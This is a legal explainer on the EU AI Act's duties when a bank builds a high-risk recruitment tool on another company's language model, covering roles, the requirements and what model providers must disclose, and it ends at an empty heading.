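# What Deployers Need to Know from Foundation Model Providers to Use AI in High-Risk Settings

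## Who is responsible when a high-risk system is built on someone else's model

A general-purpose AI model, which researchers often call a foundation model, is trained on broad data so that it can do many tasks. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini are the best-known kind. Few organisations train such a model, but far more pay for access to one and write software around it that sorts job applications, assesses borrowers, summarises patient records or answers questions about public benefits.

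The European Union's main law on these products is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Where a use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the Act makes one company responsible for showing, before the product goes into use, that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Often that company did not train the model, so it must answer for a component when another company has the training data, the test results and the information about known faults. The role each company plays determines which one is responsible and whom it can ask for this information.

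### From the model to the applicant

The Act treats models and systems separately. According to the European Commission's published answers to companies' questions, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market is the model provider. A company that builds a system on that model, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, is the system provider (the Act's term is "downstream provider"). A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. The people the system scores or makes recommendations about are at the end of the chain.

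Suppose a bank receives 20,000 job applications a year. Its software team buys access to another company's large language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For each vacancy, the bank's software sends the model the job description, the applicants' CVs and a fixed set of instructions. The model returns a score and a short justification for each applicant, and recruiters read the ranked list from the top. The bank does not retrain the model and cannot see how it works inside. An error affecting 1% of applications would affect 200 people a year.

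The arrangement is close to a real one. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with the software and compliance teams of a partner bank, and several of the co-authors are at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their recruitment system extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, turns them into numerical form, scores the match, draws up a shortlist and leaves the decision to a recruiter. A language model can do several of those steps in a single request, which makes it harder to check any one of them. The researchers also traced the information that moves between the parties:

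| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The public | A summary of the content used for training |
| Model provider | System provider | Documentation about the model, on the Model Documentation Form if the model provider has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, plus anything the two agree in writing |
| System provider | Deployer | The software and its instructions for use |
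| Deployer | Affected person | The decision, notice of the part AI played in it and, on request, an explanation |

The table omits the system provider's technical documentation, which shows how the system meets the legal requirements, because deployers do not receive it. The system provider keeps it for ten years so that authorities can inspect it, and gives deployers the instructions for use instead. Information about the underlying model therefore reaches a recruiter through two companies, either of which may regard part of it as a trade secret.

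### What makes a system high-risk

"High-risk" is a legal category, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can fall into it. The first is to be a product covered by certain EU safety legislation, or a safety component of such a product, if the product must undergo a third-party assessment. An example is a medical device that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery and suggests how much anaesthetic to give. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers particular uses in eight areas, including ranking job applicants and assessing people's credit.

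A system in a listed area must also match one of the listed uses to be high-risk. In biometrics, for example, software that identifies people remotely is high-risk, but software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be is not, even though both may compare faces.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Article 3, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The same language model can therefore be used in a tool that translates the staff newsletter, which is not high-risk, and in a tool that ranks job applicants, which is.

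The bank probably cannot rely on the Act's exception for systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. Discussing a system that evaluates candidates, the European Commission rules out the exception because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reads the draft to mean that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even where a human makes it. The bank's recruiters have the final say, but they start from the model's ranking, so the tool's influence on who gets hired is hard to deny.

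General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their makers advertise them for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is itself high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and marketing promote them. The guidelines will not be binding even once final, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

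### Buying a tool and building one

In everyday speech any organisation that puts AI to work "deploys" it. The word covers two quite different legal positions.

If the bank had bought a finished hiring tool from a software vendor, it would be a deployer. It would have to assign competent, trained staff with real authority to oversee the tool, but the vendor, as system provider, would have to show that the tool met the requirements. The bank would be legally entitled to information from the vendor, and the vendor would have to take any questions about the model to the model provider.

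The bank that builds its own tool is a system provider, even though it doesn't sell the tool. Under Article 3, anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name is a provider, and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) reaches the same result for a different reason. It describes a company that licenses a general-purpose AI system and uses its API to build a tool that filters applicants by their CVs. In Schnurr's analysis, the company becomes the provider because it has given the system a new, high-risk purpose, whether or not it has altered the technology. The help the supplier owes the bank depends on whether the bank bought a bare model or a complete general-purpose system, but in both cases the bank must carry out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets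 the requirements.

The provider of a high-risk system has many more duties than a deployer. It must also draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, register the system in an EU database, run a quality management system, keep the system's logs and correct any faults that are found. Punzi and colleagues treat the bank as the provider and its human resources department as the deployer. That is a sensible division of work, but the department is legally part of the bank, so the bank holds both roles and has no vendor to turn to.

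The bank does not also become the provider of the model. The European Commission regards a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant, which roughly means that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing instructions for a model involves no training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, also supervises systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker, with some exceptions. The bank is an outside customer, so a national authority supervises it.

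An employer that gives its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not that model's provider and need not check the model's compliance. But if the model is a general assistant, human resources staff might start using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates' skills and experience, while still ranking the candidates themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use gives the assistant a high-risk purpose and makes the employer a provider. He warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers and undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and companies that sell or use general assistants have an interest in a high threshold. With a high threshold, however, applicants could lose a job because of a comparison that nobody had assessed.

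The rule is even harder to apply to agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. An agent connected to a company's internal systems might begin sorting job candidates as part of a wider task, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment. The Act's rule depends on a person or company having changed the system's purpose, and Schnurr points out that in this case there may be no such person or company.

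### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company that starts out as a deployer can take on the provider's duties later, sometimes without noticing. Article 25, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, gives three ways in which this happens:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
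- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is easy to recognise. If the bank bought a vendor's hiring tool and used it across its subsidiaries under the bank's own name, the bank would become the provider unless the contract left the duties with the vendor. Schnurr applies the change-of-purpose route to the CV tool.

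It is harder to tell when a change counts as a substantial modification. The change must occur after the system is on the market or in service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect compliance or alter the purpose the provider assessed. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department later uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. He thinks this is probably a substantial modification. He is less sure about smaller changes that could still affect who gets an interview, such as using the tool for every vacancy in the company, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off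 through a settings page that the vendor supplied. The answer depends largely on what the vendor's original assessment covered, because a change that the vendor planned for and assessed does not count.

In one of his variants, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes markedly. Whether that is a substantial modification again depends on what was anticipated in the first assessment. The bank is in the vendor's position but has less control, because its supplier decides when to retire the old model. The bank's system could need a new assessment even though its own staff have not changed any code.

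When a company becomes a provider under Article 25(1), the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must still cooperate with the new one, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Together with the draft guidelines, this rule gives the seller of a general-purpose system two reasons to exclude high-risk uses. A clear and consistent exclusion keeps its own product out of the high-risk category and removes the duty to help customers who put it to high-risk use anyway.

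The Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems that are safety components of certain regulated physical products. The product's manufacturer becomes the AI system's provider if the system reaches the market with the product, or goes into service later, under the manufacturer's name.

### When the duties apply

Duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large training run as a single model, so a version released today under a new name may also qualify for the later deadline.

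The duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including the bank's, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, only days before the first of those dates. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act depends on. The legislators concluded that starting on time would have raised costs without justification.

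According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline for the Act's harmonised standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The supplier must already document the model, but the bank has about a year before it must prove that the hiring tool is fit for use. It may have longer, because the high-risk rules don't apply to a system lawfully in service before a cut-off date until its design changes significantly. If the bank replaced the language model at the core of its tool, it would find it hard to argue that the design had stayed the same.

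## What a high-risk assessment must establish, and who holds the facts

The bank must show in a technical file that its hiring tool meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and Annex IV lists what the file must contain. Some of the facts the bank needs are in its own records, such as the instructions it wrote for the model and the kinds of people who apply. It can find others by sending CVs to the model through the API and studying the replies. The model provider has the rest in its training records, internal test results and complaints from other customers.

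The bank can learn a good deal by testing the model from outside. For example, it can submit the same CV in Italian and in Greek to see whether the Greek version scores lower. But it can't learn from this test why the scores differ, whether the supplier already knew, or whether next month's version will do the same.

### A checklist built with a bank

The requirements are short and general, but a software team needs questions it can answer. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's staff to write such questions for AI used in recruitment. They first agreed with the staff on terms and a scenario in which the bank uses another company's language model without further training. Then, in repeated exchanges with the staff, they split Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into items that someone could check and wrote questions for each. Last, they looked for questions the bank could not answer because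 another company held the information.

The toolkit has 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions, about five per item, though one item has 22. Developers answer with evidence such as test results or risk analyses, and the compliance team decides whether the tool satisfies every item. Questions about third-party components appear under all seven articles.

The researchers have not yet tested the toolkit in user studies, so nobody knows whether two teams would reach the same verdict with it, or how long its 488 questions take to answer. No job applicants or civil society organisations helped to design it. Answering every question does not ensure that a tool is legal. The toolkit also leaves the hardest judgments to the bank, which must, for example, define an acceptable level of remaining risk and defend that definition.

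### Risks and data

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the tool. The bank must work out what harm the tool could do to applicants, both in its intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce those risks and decide whether the risk that remains after the safeguards, called the residual risk, is acceptable.

Only the bank can supply much of this. It knows who applies, how a rejection affects them and how far down the list recruiters read. Through the API it can send pairs of CVs that differ only in a name, a birth year or a gap in employment, and compare the scores. The bank needs the model provider's knowledge mainly to decide what to test. Suppose the model tends to misread dates in two-column CVs, and other customers have complained about it. A bank that has never heard of the fault might test 1,000 single-column CVs and find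 nothing. Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and the bank would struggle to argue that a fault was unforeseeable if it had never asked the provider about known faults.

The duty covers only risks that the system provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The bank cannot repair the model, but it chose the model, writes the instructions and can remove names from CVs before sending them. Using a closed model therefore exempts the bank from less of the duty than it might seem.

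Article 10 requires the data used to develop a system to suit the system's purpose and the people it will affect. Under paragraph 6, in the European Union's July 2026 wording, these rules cover only the test data if the system's development does not use techniques that involve training a model. Punzi and colleagues apply this to their scenario, because the bank builds on someone else's model and trains nothing itself, and they mark Annex IV's entry on training data as not applicable. Their reading fits the word "development", but the opposite reading is also possible, because the tool depends on a model that somebody trained and paragraph 1 covers systems that "make use of" such techniques. The bank would then have to vouch for data it has never seen. No court has ruled on which reading is correct.

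Even under the narrow reading, if the model learned a prejudice from its training data and that prejudice shows up in the scores, the bank must deal with it under Article 9.

The bank has years of old applications to use as test data. But if it treats past hiring decisions as the right answers, a model will score higher for sharing past recruiters' preferences. The toolkit includes questions on how the bank corrects for this, whether the test set is still large enough once the bank divides it by group, and whether details such as a postcode or a university stand in for ethnicity or class. Only the model provider can say which languages and countries its training data cover. It may also know whether those data included a public set of CVs that the bank uses for testing. If they did, the model could do better on the test than on new applications.

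To check for bias by ethnicity or disability, the bank needs to know who belongs to which group. The permission to process such sensitive data is now in Article 4a, not Article 10(5), where the toolkit still places it. A provider may use the data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. No other party may receive or have access to the sensitive data, which complicates testing through an API. The bank can keep the group labels on its own servers and send only the CVs. But a CV that mentions a disability charity or a church youth group is itself revealing, and it is unclear whether a supplier that processes data on the bank's behalf counts as another party. Invented CVs avoid this problem but look less like real ones.

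### The technical file and the logs

Article 11 requires a technical file, and the bank can write most of it without help. Its staff know the tool's purpose, the wording of each version of the instructions, and the settings, such as "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary. They also know why they chose this model over the alternatives, and they produce the test reports, which must be dated and signed.

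Annex IV also requires documentation of the system's general logic, the reasons for its key design choices, and the computing resources used to develop and train it. The bank can describe the software it built, but the step that turns a CV into a score happens inside the model. One of the toolkit's questions is whether the team can see the whole computation, including what third-party components do, and with a closed model the team cannot. Another question is which Annex IV entries the team could not complete, so that the gaps are at least on record.

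Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which the European Commission has to draw up. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that carry out some conformity assessments, must accept it. The form reduces paperwork but does not supply missing facts, and a large bank is not allowed to use it.

Logging, under Article 12, is the requirement the bank can come closest to meeting alone. Months after a rejection, the bank should be able to reconstruct what the tool did with an application. The logs should also help it notice when the tool has begun to present a risk or has had a substantial modification. It can store the time, the CV, the exact instructions, the model's version name, the score and what the recruiter did next. But this log can miss a change that the supplier makes without changing the version name, such as a new safety filter. If the bank sends the same 50 CVs every week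 and compares the scores, it has a fair chance of detecting such a change, but it will need the supplier to explain it.

The logs also accumulate personal data, which creates a tension between logging and data protection. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls for joint guidance on this from AI and data protection authorities.

### What recruiters can understand and correct

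The next two requirements concern the people who use the tool. According to the amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to understand its outputs and use them appropriately. It must also come with clear instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could lower its accuracy, how well it works for particular groups where appropriate, and how long it should last. The bank's software team writes these instructions for the human resources department. The team can measure accuracy itself, but it can't promise that the tool will last five years if the supplier retires the model after two.

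The short justification that the model writes beside each score is also generated text, and it need not describe how the model arrived at the score. Punzi and colleagues warn that such explanations may be unreliable. The bank can check them with an ablation test, which means removing one detail from the input and running the model again. If the justification cites an applicant's eight years in risk analysis as a strength, but the score stays the same when the bank deletes those years, the justification has probably misled the recruiter. The supplier may have studied whether the justifications are reliable by examining the model's internal workings, which the bank cannot access.

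Small differences in score can also mislead. If the same CV scores anywhere from 71 to 76 on repeated runs, a two-point gap between adjacent candidates on the list means very little. The toolkit includes a question about how recruiters will learn this.

Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must understand its limits, resist the habit of trusting it, and be able to override or stop it. Nearly all the facts needed here are about the bank's own staff: their training, their workload and their authority to disagree. The bank can also test its recruiters by planting CVs that the tool has scored wrongly and counting how many they catch. The ranked list makes oversight harder, because recruiters may never see a strong candidate whom the tool wrongly puts in 180th place. To catch such errors, they would also have to review a random sample from the bottom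 of the list.

In some designs, the tool passes an application to a person instead of scoring it when the model is uncertain. This works only if the model's signs of uncertainty match its mistakes. The bank can test that on its own CVs, and the supplier may know where those signs are least reliable.

### Accuracy and attacks

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as the tool is in use. Accuracy has no obvious meaning when the tool ranks job applicants. The bank could compare the tool's scores with those of experienced recruiters, but recruiters disagree. It could compare them with later performance at work, but it has that information only about people it hired. Punzi and colleagues include questions on who sets the correct score and whether it is subjective. The bank has to decide what counts as a correct score, because it can't get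 that answer from the supplier's documents.

Robustness means that the tool handles faults and unusual inputs, and the bank can test much of this itself. It can submit damaged files, simulate an outage and rerun its tests after each update. It can also try attacks that applicants might use, such as hiding keywords or instructions in a CV in white text that the software reads but a recruiter does not see.

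Other attacks would be hard for the bank to detect. Someone might have added harmful material to the training data (data poisoning) or tampered with the stored model. Testing the model on a few thousand CVs is unlikely to reveal either, so the bank depends on the provider to describe its security and any known weaknesses.

Under the July 2026 amendments, a system that meets the conditions of Regulation 2024/2847, the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This helps vendors more than it helps a bank that builds a tool for itself, because that regulation concerns products placed on the market.

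### What an open model adds

Some model providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run a copy. Punzi and colleagues concentrate on closed models because they are the harder case and because many companies prefer them. For a sample of questions about scoring, however, they list the evidence that a developer could collect with either kind:

| Question | Evidence with any model | Additional evidence with an open model |
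|---|---|---|
| Could the scores discriminate? | Tests with varied applicant profiles, comparison of scores across groups | Results on benchmark datasets |
| Which details of a CV drive the score? | The instructions given to the model, ablation tests, expert opinion | Measurements of each detail's influence, taken from the model itself |
| How does the system compute the score? | The supplier's model documentation, reasons for the choice of metrics | The scoring algorithm |
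| Can recruiters interpret a score? | Explanation methods that work on the output alone | Methods that use the model's internal representations |
| What if the third-party model changes? | Version control, fallback plans, alerts for unusual output | Reports of tests that catch a decline after a change |

The division is less sharp than it appears in the table. A bank can run a benchmark, or repeat its tests after an update, through an API without seeing the weights. An open model gives the bank a copy that nobody else can alter or retire, and lets it test on its own servers, so the sensitive data under Article 4a need not go to a supplier. The bank can also inspect the model's internal calculations, although Punzi and colleagues note that even open models remain hard to understand. The weights do not come with the training data or a list of known faults.

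### The deployer's own duties

A deployer of a high-risk system has duties under Article 26, regardless of who built the system. According to Teichmann's summary, besides providing trained staff for oversight, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor performance and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers must also ensure the quality of input data to the extent they control it, and stop using a system that poses a risk. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists two further duties: to tell workers and their representatives before a high-risk system is used in the workplace, and to tell people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them. The second duty covers the bank's applicants. The first also applies if the bank ranks its own employees for internal vacancies.

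For most of these duties, the bank needs only facts about its own organisation. Monitoring is the exception, because staff can't recognise unusual behaviour unless they know what is normal and which faults to watch for. If the supplier discovers in March that the model mishandles foreign qualifications and tells nobody until June, recruiters may keep using a faulty tool for three months without breaking any instruction. Under the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the bank, as a financial institution, fulfils the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, but it still has to notice such a fault.

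The bank will also need a data protection impact assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires one when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, and systematic scoring of job applicants probably meets that test. The bank has to describe the processing and its purpose, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and set out its safeguards. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to use the information they receive under Article 13 of that Act in this assessment.

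That information covers only part of what the assessment needs. The instructions for use describe how a system performs, but they need not cover where the model provider stores the CVs that pass through its API, how long it keeps them, who can read them, or whether it trains new models on them. Testing will not show this either, so the bank has to get it from the supplier, usually in the data processing contract.

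### Who owes a fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers owe a further assessment, of how their use of the system may affect people's fundamental rights. The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* names two groups. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services owe it for the high-risk uses in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. Any deployer, public or private, owes it for systems that assess people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The answer for the bank therefore changes with the use:

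| Use | Assessment owed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A private bank ranks job applicants | No | It is not a public body, and recruitment is not on the list for all deployers |
| The same bank scores people who apply for loans | Yes | Assessing people's creditworthiness is on that list |
| The same bank assesses companies for loans | No | The credit category covers natural persons only |
| The same bank looks for financial fraud | No | Annex III excludes fraud detection from the credit category |
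| A city council ranks job applicants | Yes | It is a public body |

Taylor Wessing, however, lists fraud among the uses that require an assessment, but the exception in Annex III makes that hard to accept. For recruitment, the answer would change if the bank were governed by public law, as some state development banks may be, or if its business counted as a public service. The Act's recitals give education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services, but not ordinary banking.

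The toolkit includes a question about how the bank's fundamental rights impact assessment addresses the rights most at stake, but a private bank recruiting staff does not have to carry out such an assessment. Punzi and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of Article 27 to later work. The bank must still manage risks to applicants' fundamental rights under Article 9, because it is the system's provider.

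Where the duty applies, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how to complain. When judging the possible harm, it must consider what the system provider has told it under Article 13. If the model provider never told the system provider that the model misreads foreign payslips, a bank that bought the system provider's credit tool would not learn this from the instructions, and its assessment could omit the risk. The law firm Freshfields notes that the deployer must complete the assessment before first use and update it later. It must also send the results to the national authority. Since the July 2026 amendments, the deployer may reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment, and the AI Office is to produce a questionnaire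 to simplify the work.

### The bank's request to the model provider

Commentators disagree about how much of this information the bank will receive without a special request. Teichmann argues that standard model documentation gives system providers what they need for their own risk management. Punzi and colleagues are less optimistic, since the Act guarantees customers only part of the documentation that authorities may see. The requirements support their view. Much of what the bank lacks concerns hiring specifically, or events after the supplier has written its documents, and a general description of a model is unlikely to include either.

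Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information and help the supplier will give, so the bank needs a list of what to ask for. The list should first describe the use, including the exact model version, the languages of the CVs and job descriptions, and the number of applications a year. The bank should also invite the supplier to write "not known" or "not tested" wherever that is true, so that it knows what it must test itself.

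| | The bank asks the model provider for | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement of whether the model is suitable for scoring job applicants, and on what conditions | Article 9, risk management |
| 2 | Known faults in reading, summarising, scoring or ranking documents about people, including faults that other customers have reported, with their triggers and frequency | Article 9(2), known and foreseeable risks |
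| 3 | Results and methods of any tests for different treatment by sex, age, ethnicity, disability or nationality | Articles 9(2) and 10(2)(f), examination of bias; Article 27 if the bank also scores credit |
| 4 | The languages, countries and years that the training data cover, and whether they include the public CV collections that the bank uses for testing | Article 10, test data; Annex IV(2)(d), if training data count |
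| 5 | A description of the model's design, its training method, the main choices behind them and the computing resources used | Annex IV(2)(b) and (c), technical documentation |
| 6 | A version name that always refers to the same model, and a list of anything that can change behind it, such as filters | Article 12, logging; Annex IV(1)(c) |
| 7 | The planned retirement date, and six months' notice of any replacement, with both versions available for comparison | Article 13(3)(e), expected lifetime; Annex IV(2)(f), planned changes |
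| 8 | Evidence on whether the model's written justifications reflect the basis of its scores, and whether its signs of uncertainty match its errors | Articles 13 and 14(4), interpretation and oversight |
| 9 | Recommended settings, and how much the output varies when the input stays the same | Article 15(1), consistent performance |
| 10 | Protections against data poisoning, tampering and hidden instructions, with any known weaknesses | Article 15(5), cybersecurity |
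| 11 | Where the supplier stores CVs and outputs, for how long, who can read them, and whether it trains on them | GDPR Article 35, data protection impact assessment; Article 4a, sensitive data |
| 12 | Enough access to the exact version in use to repeat large tests, and permission to show the results to authorities | Article 9(6) to (8), testing; Article 11, technical documentation |
| 13 | A named contact, and notice within a fixed number of days when the supplier learns of a serious fault | Article 26(5), monitoring and suspension |

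## What model providers disclose

Before sending that request, the bank can check what its model provider must already document. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documents about the model, a detailed one for authorities and a shorter one for companies that build systems on it. The bank receives the shorter one. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

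### Two files on one model

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the authorities' file covers how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The provider hands it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of this file, and Annex XII does the same for the system providers' file. The table compares the two lists, as they appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* and the European Commission's *Annex XII*:

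| Information about the model | Authorities (Annex XI) | System providers (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, suitable types of system, acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Release date, methods of distribution, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with their maximum size |
| Tools and instructions for building the model into a system | Yes | Yes |
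| How the model works with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions | No | Yes |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated them | Yes | Yes |
| Amount, scope and main characteristics of the data, and how the provider obtained and selected them | Yes | No |
| Checks for unsuitable data sources and for bias in the data | Yes | No |
| Training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
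| Computing power, training time and energy use | Yes | No |
| Test methods and results, including how the provider looked for limitations | Only for models with systemic risk | No |
| Adversarial testing, and adaptations such as fine-tuning | Only for models with systemic risk | No |
| How the software components fit together | Only for models with systemic risk | No |

Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could do serious harm across the EU market. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

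With the shorter file, the bank's engineers can connect the model to their software, but they can't learn how often the model makes mistakes, or what kind. Annex XII mentions testing only once, to require information about the data used, such as their type and origin. A supplier could truthfully write that it tested the model on licensed text in several languages and leave out that the model did badly in three of them.

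Punzi and colleagues call the shorter list a strict subset of the longer one, which is nearly right, as the only items it adds for system providers are technical details such as software versions and maximum input length. They argue that system providers would need the fuller documentation to work out which compliance measures to take. The Commission could partly meet this need without reopening the Act, because Article 53 lets it amend both annexes as technology develops.

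### Whether the shorter list is enough

Article 53(1)(b) sets two conditions for the documents that suppliers give to system providers. The documents must contain at least the items in Annex XII, and they must give system providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with the Act. A supplier might know, for example, that its model misreads dates in two-column CVs. No item in Annex XII covers that fact, so whether the supplier must disclose it depends on how one reads Article 53(1)(b).

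On the narrow reading, a supplier meets its duty by completing the list. Teichmann describes the duty as supplying the information listed in Annex XII. The wording of the Article gives him some support. It expressly mentions testing and evaluation results in the paragraph on the authorities' file but not in the paragraph on the system providers' file, so the legislators may have meant test results for authorities alone. A fixed list is also practical, because a supplier with 100,000 business customers can send them all the same file but can't work out what each one needs to comply.

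Teichmann nevertheless expects system providers to receive more than the Annex XII list contains. He compares the required documents to a model card, which researchers proposed in 2019 as a standard summary of a model. He describes such a card as including results for different groups of people, known risks and failure modes, none of which Annex XII requires.

On the broad reading, the list is only a minimum. CMS advises model providers to document capabilities, limitations and integration in enough detail for customers to use the model safely and meet their own legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the information is likewise meant to let system providers understand the model and fulfil their obligations. Punzi and colleagues go further and argue, based on Recital 101 in the Act's explanatory preamble, that a supplier should state clearly whether its model suits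 the intended high-risk use, and on what conditions.

The broad reading fits the text better. If the list were always enough, the condition about a "good understanding" would be redundant. Also, no item in Annex XII concerns limitations, so a supplier could complete the list without disclosing any limitations.

Even so, the duty has limits. Recital 101, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for "proportionate transparency measures". A duty to share what the supplier understands is also hard to interpret as a duty to find out more. If the supplier has never tested its model on CVs, it has no results to share, and Article 53 does not clearly require it to run the test.

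Trade secrets are harder, because the Article protects them but does not specify how far. It also requires everyone who obtains information under it to keep that information confidential, "including trade secrets". The bank could argue that this rule implies suppliers will share some secrets with customers. The supplier could reply that the rule is meant for the authorities, who receive much more information. The bank has the better case on the date fault, since a warning about two-column CVs reveals almost nothing about how the supplier built the model.

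### The Model Documentation Form

Most large model providers use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 53. In its transparency chapter, Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the Model Documentation Form, a template that combines the two annexes. Boxes beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or system providers:

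| Part of the Form | For system providers | For authorities only |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider's legal name; model name and its public versions; release dates; any earlier model it derives from | Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic |
| Model properties | Architecture; types of input and output, with maximum sizes; number of parameters, as a range | Design specifications; exact number of parameters (AI Office only) |
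| Distribution and licences | Ways for system providers to get access; type of licence; any code or data on offer | Distribution channels in the EU, with the level of access; the licence itself |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses; suitable or unsuitable types of system; means of integration; required hardware and software | None |
| Training process | None | Main stages and methods; key design choices and the reasons for them |
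| Data for training, testing and validation | Type; broad categories of source; how the provider cleaned and processed them | How the provider obtained and selected them; amount; subjects, regions and languages covered; measures against unsuitable sources; measures against bias |
| Computing power | None | Training time; amount of computation; method of measurement |
| Energy | None | Energy used for training; computation needed to run the model; methods of measurement |

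Most of the fields for system providers also go to authorities, but a few, such as the required hardware and software, go only to system providers. When a field requires a figure, the AI Office often gets an exact number, while national authorities get a rounded number or a range.

Annex XII lists the number of parameters, so it appears to require that system providers get the exact figure. The Form gives them only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion, though the difference hardly matters for a hiring tool.

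A more important gap is that the Form has no field for test results or known faults. The closest is a field for unsuitable types of system, although Punzi and colleagues write that the Form encourages providers to record known limitations. Even authorities do not get test results through it. The Code covers evaluations of models with systemic risk in its separate chapter on safety and security.

The Form is also short. Oliver and Bommasani recommend a length for most of the descriptive fields, from 20 words on architecture to 400 on measures against unsuitable data. The recommended lengths for the fields that system providers see total about 1,120 words, including 300 on data processing. The fields that only authorities see add about 1,900 words.

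The "intended uses" field, one of the most useful, lets the supplier describe either what the model is for or which uses are restricted or prohibited. A supplier that describes what the model is for could write "data analysis" and "decision support", which might or might not include ranking job applicants. A supplier that lists restricted or prohibited uses could include fraud and surveillance but not mention recruitment, leaving the bank to guess whether recruitment is allowed.

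The division can be odd. System providers do not receive the field on bias, which describes how the supplier deals with bias in the training data, but a national authority may obtain it through the AI Office. One reason the Form lists for such a request is to assess a high-risk system that another company has built on the model. The authority examining the bank's hiring tool could therefore read about measures against bias that the bank did not know about when it assessed the tool.

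### Additional requests and the 14-day limit

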